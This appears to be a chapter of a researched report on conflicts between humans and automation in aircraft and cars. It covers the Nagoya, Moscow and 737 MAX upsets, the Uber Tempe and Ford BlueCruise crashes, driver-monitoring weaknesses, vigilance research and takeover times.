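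The clearest warning came at Moscow on 11 February 1991, when air traffic control told the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 to go around. The lightly loaded aircraft climbed steeply, and the pilot pushed the column forward to soften the climb. The autopilot trimmed against him until the stabiliser was 12 degrees nose-up and the elevator 14 degrees nose-down. At about 1,500 feet the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off. Unlike in the previous mode, force on the column disconnected the autopilot in this one, and it disconnected because the pilot was still pushing.

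Now only the elevator was holding the nose down, against a stabiliser near its limit and engines at high thrust. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed dropped to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, fell to about 1,490 feet and pitched up again. It climbed like this four times, reaching 11,755 feet on the last, while the crew believed that the autopilot was still on. They recovered, with nobody hurt, after reducing thrust and inadvertently moving the trim.

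The Moscow upset shows why an autopilot has to disconnect early. If it switches off after it has moved the stabiliser a long way, the pilot gets back a badly unbalanced aircraft and may not realise it.

Airbus corrected the design in stages. A 1988 change let pilots disconnect the A300-600's autopilot by applying force to the column, except in go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing. In June 1993, more than two years after Moscow, Airbus offered a further change that extended this to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that this change would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and kept the aircraft in balance.

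China Airlines had received the bulletin in July 1993. Airbus had labelled it "recommended" rather than "mandatory" and had not clearly explained the reasons for it, so the airline decided to modify its flight computers as they came in for repair. None came in for repair before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that the airline finished the work in about four months once the Taiwanese authorities ordered it in May 1994.

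### The 737 MAX

In its 1994 letter, the NTSB contrasted the Airbus design with those of Boeing and Douglas, whose autopilots had several ways of disconnecting when a pilot opposed them. The safeguards it listed included switches that stopped the electric trim when the pilot moved the column firmly the other way. About two decades later, Boeing added a function to the 737 MAX that bypassed this kind of safeguard.

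The function was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose when it was already high. MCAS compensated by trimming the stabiliser nose-down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The pilot would probably be pulling back on the column then, so Boeing designed MCAS to keep trimming anyway. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

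Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the false reading set off a stall warning at takeoff, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, trimmed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

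A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and reached their destination. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit with them. The next crew had the same switches but did not use them.

Nothing in the cockpit showed either crew that MCAS was active, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display. The crews got several alarms about the effects of the bad sensor reading but none about its cause.

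Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as "runaway" trim, a known emergency, and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the trim movement without the other alarms a faulty sensor would cause. MCAS also stopped and restarted, which made it harder to recognise as a runaway.

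The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first accident. A sensor failed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and the pilots did switch off the electric trim. By then the stabiliser was well nose-down and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the load on the tail. They evidently switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

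The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS in their 2022 report. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the report gave too little weight to the crew's actions, which included leaving the engines at takeoff thrust. The two explanations are compatible. The resulting high speed made recovery harder, but the emergency would have been far less severe if MCAS had not been able to move the stabiliser on the basis of a single false reading.

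The FAA cleared a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates once for each real rise in the angle of attack instead of repeating. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training and a working alert for sensor disagreement.

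The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser addresses the conflict most directly. On the A300, the outcome depended on whether the pilot's force on the controls would disconnect the autopilot. The new MCAS can still act against the pilot, but it can no longer move the stabiliser too far for the pilot to counteract.

### When the person defeats the machine

If a person can always override an automated system, the system cannot stop that person's dangerous commands. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as a Level 2 system. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, the car's data indicate that he overrode the system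 by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. That is compatible with the NTSB's finding that the system was both engaged and overridden. The agency has not said whether the car was still steering when the driver took control of the speed.

The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of the Texas crash, although The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says the agency has already concluded that the driver caused it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has opened its own investigation. The data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He said that he had passed out, according to The Next Web, which also reports searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest what he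 thought of the software but do not show what he was doing in the last seconds. A Tesla executive wrote in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the accelerator was still down after the impact. An unconscious driver might keep a foot on the pedal, but so might one who had mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

An accelerator that overrides the automation can be useful. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 drivers of partly automated cars. One said his car tended to brake to a stop on hilltops, which he attributed to its failure to detect the road on the far side. If another vehicle is close behind, he needs the accelerator to work immediately.

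But getting over a hill does not take full power, and a car that can steer itself through a neighbourhood usually has some estimate of the speed limit and where the road ends. It could respond normally to moderate pressure on the pedal but limit acceleration when an extreme command makes no sense in its surroundings. Regulators have accepted this principle for one narrow case. A United Nations regulation on pedal errors covers cars that limit acceleration when the driver floors the pedal from a standstill with an obstacle just ahead. That regulation would not have helped in Katy, where the car was already moving.

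### Taking control by accident

A person may also take over without meaning to. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it sorted 467 crashes into three groups. In one group, of 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver's own input inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. Cruise control normally stayed on when this happened, so the car could keep its speed while nobody steered.

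The figure covers only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers cancel the steering by accident and notice in time. NHTSA noted that some other manufacturers' systems suspend lane centring while the driver steers and resume it afterwards. A driver who nudges the wheel in such a car loses the assistance only briefly and does not have to switch it back on.

Designers have to compromise on how much force a driver needs to override automated steering. A low threshold lets the driver steer around an obstacle easily, but a hand shifting on the wheel may also cross it. Raising the threshold prevents these accidental takeovers but makes drivers push harder against the steering when they want control. Many cars also check that the driver's hands are on the wheel by sensing small turning forces, so the driver has to apply enough force to pass the check but not enough to cancel the automated steering.

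The best-known accidental takeover in aviation happened in March 1994, when the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong let his 16-year-old son sit at the controls with the autopilot on. According to AeroInside's *Aeroflot A313 near Novosibirsk on Mar 23rd 1994*, the boy unintentionally disconnected the part of the autopilot that controlled roll, while the part that controlled pitch still worked to hold altitude. The crew never recovered the aircraft, and all 75 people on board died. The *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS* (1994) notes that it was night but the weather was good.

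The Aeroflot aircraft and the Teslas both allowed a partial disconnection, which is more misleading than a complete one because the functions still working suggest that the automation is on. A designer can reduce the risk by switching off related functions together or by clearly announcing which function the person now controls.

### Which side should win?

The simplest rule is that the human always wins. Under this rule, the autopilots at Nagoya would have disconnected when the first officer pushed against them, and MCAS would have stopped when the captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back. The rule would not have saved the woman in Katy, and it can be just as dangerous in an aircraft. Near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the column when a stall warning came on. A device called a stick pusher then moved the column forward to lower the nose,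 and he pulled against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people.

A person can override a machine by taking control until they hand it back or, less reliably, by holding the machine off for as long as they keep pushing. According to the FAA, in September 1993 the automation of an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti began a go-around the pilot did not want. He held the thrust levers back by hand and continued, but during the landing one lever slipped from his grip and went to full forward thrust. With other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway and ended up in a lagoon.

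Under the opposite rule, the machine enforces limits. Airbus adopted it for the A320, which entered service in 1988, and for its later airliners. Computers in these aircraft keep the pilot's commands within a safe range, a method engineers call *envelope protection*. In normal operation, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull the nose up far enough to stall, however hard they move the stick. Boeing chose softer limits for the 777. Its controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

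Hard limits would probably have prevented the Colgan stall. They had helped a month earlier, when US Airways flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. Because of the limits, the captain could pull the stick back to slow the descent without stalling, and all 155 people on board survived.

Hard limits depend on the machine's measurements, however. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze during the climb out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the two matching readings and rejected the third, which was right. The protection pushed the nose down as if a stall were near, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and later disabled the protection by switching off part of the air-data system. Close to the ground, they might not have had time. Boeing's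 soft limits let pilots override such a fault more quickly, but they also let a frightened pilot pull through the resistance. Accident records do not show which design is safer, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

A protection can also cause trouble when it works correctly but the crew does not expect it. In September 1994, an A310 approaching Paris Orly went two knots over the speed limit for its flaps. The automation changed mode and began moving the thrust levers forward. According to the French findings quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA, Saturday 24 September 1994*, the crew had difficulty understanding why. The captain trimmed the stabilizer nose-up while holding the elevator nose-down, so this time one person was commanding the two surfaces against each other. The nose rose to about 59 degrees and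 the aircraft stalled. The crew recovered at 830 feet.

Designers can also let the situation determine whether the person or the machine prevails. A fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance, for example, takes control only when a crash is imminent. Similarly, when the modified A300 was in go-around mode, a pilot's force on the controls disconnected the autopilot above 400 feet but not below. Airbus reasoned that pilots so close to the ground would need only slight corrections.

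This rule would have prevented the Nagoya accident, where the conflict began at about 1,000 feet. But the NTSB warned that a pilot could still push against the autopilot below 400 feet, and that the stabiliser would have time to reach its limit before landing. It recommended that such a push disconnect the autopilot at any height. Pilots also had to remember the 400-foot boundary, because pushing the column would have a different effect above and below it.

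## Why do supervisors miss the moment when they are needed, and does monitoring them help?

A rule about whose command takes priority helps only when both the person and the system give one, and in many accidents with automated vehicles the supervisor gives none. The vehicle encounters something it cannot handle while the person who should step in is looking elsewhere, or is looking ahead without taking in what is there. Many cars now have a *driver monitoring system*, a set of sensors and rules that estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings.

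### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. The remaining tasks are to monitor whether the automatic system is working and, when it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. Both fade without use, and the automation has removed the daily practice that maintained them. The operator also needs more skill than usual at that moment, because something has already gone wrong. Someone who has just been called to act must decide on very little information, and cannot use wider knowledge of the plant until there has been time to check and think. Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about information, and Barry Strauch repeats it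 in *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute that borrows her title.

People struggle to monitor automatic controllers. A company installs one because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer uses more data than a person can, the person has no good way to tell whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". She also cited research showing that people watch poorly for rare events after about half an hour. An alarm could watch for them instead, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm failed.

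She proposed better alarms and displays, automatic shutdown where a plant can stop safely, regular periods of manual control, and simulator training. She also noted that simulators cannot prepare operators for faults that nobody has foreseen.

Her argument only partly applies to cars. A driver who uses lane centring on the motorway still steers through town every day, so loss of manual skill is probably a smaller problem than it is for an airline pilot. The monitoring problem still fully applies, and a car at motorway speed cannot simply shut down.

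*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge, argues that her field tends to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control, although few of the field's solutions would work without that variability. Designers keep a supervisor because people can improvise, but supervisors have to notice that they are needed before they can do so.

### What the experiments found

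The half-hour limit goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why British radar operators missed targets during the Second World War. His participants watched a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank dial and pressed a key when it made an occasional double jump. In results he published in 1948, they missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

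Supervisors can miss failures because they are attending to other work, not only because they are bored. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people two flying tasks to do by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants were supposed to catch the faults it missed. They overlooked far more of these when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Participants did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Those with other tasks had evidently shifted their attention to the work that seemed to need it, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

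Strauch describes an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an autopilot. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy summarises a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were also worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored, especially in heavy traffic. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than in manual work.

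Supervisors of very reliable systems have almost no chance to learn about failures from experience. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure. Someone supervising such a system for 2,000 hours a year would wait 5,000 years, on average, to see it fail.

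Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did across Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions, which range from gathering information to acting. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though somewhat less consistently. Situation awareness got worse, as did performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. By that distinction, they are more likely with adaptive cruise control than with a collision warning, which leaves the driver to choose the action.

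The meta-analysis summarised the statistical significance of the effects, so it shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Researchers also dispute whether the trade-off applies to skilled people doing complex work. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had found no trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of their claim. The nuclear result matters for control rooms like the one simulated, but it gives little reason to doubt the trade-off in cars, where the supervisors are ordinary drivers with no special training.

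Supervisors' minds can also wander for reasons unrelated to trust, so learned trust in the machine may not fully explain why people stop monitoring it. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Mind wandering also makes driver monitoring harder, because a camera can detect a driver who has turned to a screen much more easily than one who is daydreaming.

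### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if the system made a mistake.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

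The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the system did not alert her when the delay began, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. She took hold of the wheel almost at the instant of the collision, which happened at 39 mph.

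A camera in the car showed that she spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before. For nearly all the time in which she could have prevented the collision, the car had detected an object ahead without giving her any sign of it, and she was looking away.

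The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while the test system was driving. The camera in the car only recorded, so it could not prompt an operator to look back at the road. Supervisors could have spotted phone use in the footage, but they seldom reviewed it.

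### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with a hands-free mode for selected motorways that Ford has mapped in detail. In this mode, a camera checks that the driver keeps watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

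The first happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, on a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was standing in the centre lane. Its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

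The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. Both other drivers died.

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found traces of cannabis. A picture from the monitoring camera shows her holding what appears to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide by driving under the influence, according to the Associated Press.

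### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, though drivers might reasonably expect it to. It defined stationary vehicles as those the sensors had never detected moving. Ford's reason was that radar picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports as well as cars. At long range the system is more likely to select the wrong object, and braking suddenly for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit. Both drivers were therefore supervising a system with a major limitation that even a careful reading of the manual would not have revealed.

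Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such speed limit for vehicles. It brakes only when radar and camera data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the system registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence level was zero and braking required five. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it. The San Antonio car did not store the equivalent data. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of sensors to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to trigger braking in such conditions.

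The Philadelphia driver's speed reduced the time she had to notice the stopped Elantra. At 45 mph, she could have seen it for almost eight seconds rather than about five, if nothing blocked her view. A car that swerved around the Elantra just ahead of her may have hidden it for part of that time. BlueCruise did not require her to use Ford's speed-limiting cruise control, which reads speed signs. Even with it on, she could have set it to 20 mph above the limit and driven through the work zone at 65 mph.

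A US rule that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require automatic emergency braking, which can protect people even when the driver never looks up. The system must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least apply the brakes at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. In the injury data the agency cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

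The NTSB attributed both drivers' distraction to overreliance. The evidence is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was sober, knew his car well and had twice looked away long enough to set off an alert in the half-minute before the crash. Overreliance is still an inference there, because the NTSB never interviewed him and he told Ford that he had been paying attention. In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and a phone could have caused a similar crash in a car without automation. The driver's reliance on BlueCruise may have encouraged her to use the phone, but the records are not enough to separate the effect of that reliance from the effect of the alcohol.

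### How the camera judged the drivers

The Mach-E's monitoring camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software uses the driver's eyes and head to estimate the direction of gaze, then assigns it to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze falls in the windscreen zone.

If the driver looks away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still does not look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.

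At 74.7 mph, a car covers 33.4 metres a second, or about 167 metres before the first alert. The timer also reset whenever the software detected a glance at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without an alert, looking away from the road 96 per cent of the time.

The San Antonio driver did something similar just before the crash:

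| Time before impact | Where he was looking | Distance covered | Response of the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 s | Away from the road for at least 5 s | at least 167 m | Message and chime |
| 8 s | Away from the road for at least 5 s | at least 167 m | Message and chime |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 47 m | None |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 13 m | Timer reset |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 53 m | None |
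| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 13 m | Timer reset |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 33 m | None |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 7 m | Timer reset |

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for a total of one second, and the software classified him as attentive throughout.

People easily miss an unexpected hazard in glances this short. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, Anna Kosovicheva and colleagues showed people brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A stopped car on a nearly empty motorway is rarer than the hazards in that study. Looking away also slows the response afterwards. In a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, drivers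 took about two seconds to react to a hazard after glances inside the car of more than 1.6 seconds, and about 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds.

The Philadelphia driver defeated the camera in a different way, possibly without trying to. The software recorded her as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds, and rated her attentive with high confidence. NTSB investigators put another person in a Mach-E in the same posture, with a phone at the top of the wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera could not detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so the software classified looking at the phone the same way as looking over it.

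Ford designed the system to detect only distraction, so it could not detect that she had been drinking either. Ford's separate drowsiness warning works from variations in the driver's steering, so it cannot operate when the car is steering itself.

### What the rules require

Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars and publishes safety ratings, asks more of driver monitoring than Ford's system delivered.

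| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Distance covered by then at 74.7 mph | 167 m | 100 m |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert at 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

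The shorter alert time would have made no difference in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, because none of the driver's looks at the screen lasted three seconds. Euro NCAP's cumulative count could have made a difference. He had looked away for at least five seconds up to the second alert, and for another four after it. Unless he looked at the road for two full seconds in between, which the records do not show, the count would have reached nine to twelve seconds by impact. That might have triggered a warning, but perhaps too late for him to stop. Detecting the phone would have been more useful in Philadelphia, where the driver set off an alert by looking away 26 seconds before the crash but appeared to be watching the road for the last five.

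Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, sets legal conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. The car must monitor the driver's engagement, escalate its warnings, and make a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. If a driver repeatedly fails to engage, the car must disable the system until the next start. The European Union has also required a camera-based distraction warning, which covers manual driving too, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

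The United States does not apply the UN rules and has no performance standard of its own for driver monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the eyes and head, hold up a rectangular object in place of a phone, and attach a weight to the wheel to see whether the system mistakes it for a hand. Of the first 14 systems IIHS rated, 11 were "poor". *Consumer Reports* also rates such systems, and the NTSB notes that the two organisations sometimes disagree about the same car.

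The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up a driver's short glances away, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warns earlier. It had already asked for performance standards in 2020, after a man playing a game on his phone died in a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California.

### Do warnings and lockouts keep drivers attentive?

Many cars monitor drivers by checking for turning force on the wheel, which is a poor measure of attention. In the first fatal US crash with a partly automated car, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla had been on Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in all. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can also hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. Cameras prevent that trick and measure something closer to attention.

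Warnings change what drivers do, but drivers who are watching the road can still fail to intervene. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo and elsewhere reported test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, so a camera that measures gaze would not have detected a problem. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, but some of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

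On the road, drivers also adapt to the warnings. Homendy cites a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers, as they got used to the safeguards in partly automated cars, learned the sequence of alerts and used the intervals for other activities. The NTSB cites another study of everyday driving, by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2025), in which drivers using a hands-on system got a first warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Such frequent warnings can become routine prompts to touch the wheel.

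Better automation seems to make the problem worse, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Ian Reagan and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system than with an earlier one from the same carmaker, because the newer system could steer for longer without interruption. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes of partly automated car, between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving.

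A *lockout*, which denies the system to a driver who keeps ignoring warnings, gives drivers a reason to stay attentive, because otherwise they lose something they like. There is little evidence that it works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy four months later, partly because cars with the new software kept crashing. The remedy did not prevent every crash, but without the number of miles driven before and after, we cannot tell whether it made crashes less frequent.

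The timing of a lockout also matters. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* argues that the automation should hand over only when it is less reliable than the person at that moment. A driver who has just ignored several warnings is probably less reliable than the automation, so it is safer for the car to keep steering while it slows down, and to block the next activation.

### Convenience or safety?

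Ford replied that it "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations. Its spokesperson told CNN's Alexandra Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the NTSB's findings, but it doesn't address the agency's criticism of the design, including a timer that reset after 0.2 seconds, as Ford had intended.

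Ford and other carmakers say that partial automation does not replace the driver, who must be ready to take control at any time. Homendy accused the industry of sending the opposite message in its marketing. The Associated Press reported that at the hearing she showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra. Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering and computing at George Mason University, told the news agency that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

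The strongest evidence on crash rates comes from IIHS. Jessica Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After she allowed for differences such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

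That study covered cars from model years 2013 to 2019, which predate BlueCruise. It also compared cars that had the system with cars that did not, whether or not the driver was using it at the time, so the average could hide a benefit or harm during use. Tesla has published figures in which its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and Tesla's cars are newer than the average car. Neither comparison shows how hands-free systems affect the risk on a given stretch of motorway.

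The case for crash avoidance features is much stronger. Cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes, according to an IIHS study that Homendy cites. These features act only in an emergency and leave the rest of the driving to the driver, so drivers have little reason to stop watching the road. Homendy said she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but leaves lane centring off because she knows she would get distracted.

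## How long does a person need to take back control?

A warning can make a distracted driver look up, but the driver then has to work out what is happening before responding usefully. The time this takes matters most at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road until the car sounds a takeover request. The *time budget* is the time between that request and the moment the car reaches its limit, such as an obstacle it cannot pass or the end of the motorway. The driver's takeover time, which runs from the request to the first control action, must leave enough of the time budget to finish the manoeuvre.

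### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone while the car drives itself in the middle lane of a motorway. Roadworks close the lane ahead, and the car sounds a takeover request. The driver now has to:

1. notice the request,
2. look up at the road,
3. understand that the lane is closing and see whether another car is alongside,
4. choose between braking and changing lanes,
5. put the phone down, reach the wheel and pedals, and steer or brake, and
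6. stabilise the car on its new path.

Researchers divide the process of taking back control in slightly different ways. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, begins with the driver's attention moving back to the road. Some steps overlap. A driver can grab the wheel while still checking the mirrors, so the first control action may come before the driver has understood the situation or chosen what to do.

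Many experimenters count a takeover as soon as the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without a plan. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, describes a 2009 experiment by Natasha Merat and Hamish Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving, because they were less aware of the situation.

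A short takeover time can be a sign of danger. For example, a driver who swerves after a second and a half and hits the car alongside would score better on takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes safely after four seconds.

### What the experiments measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one study, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. The longest average came from a study in which the takeover request started a 60-second countdown.

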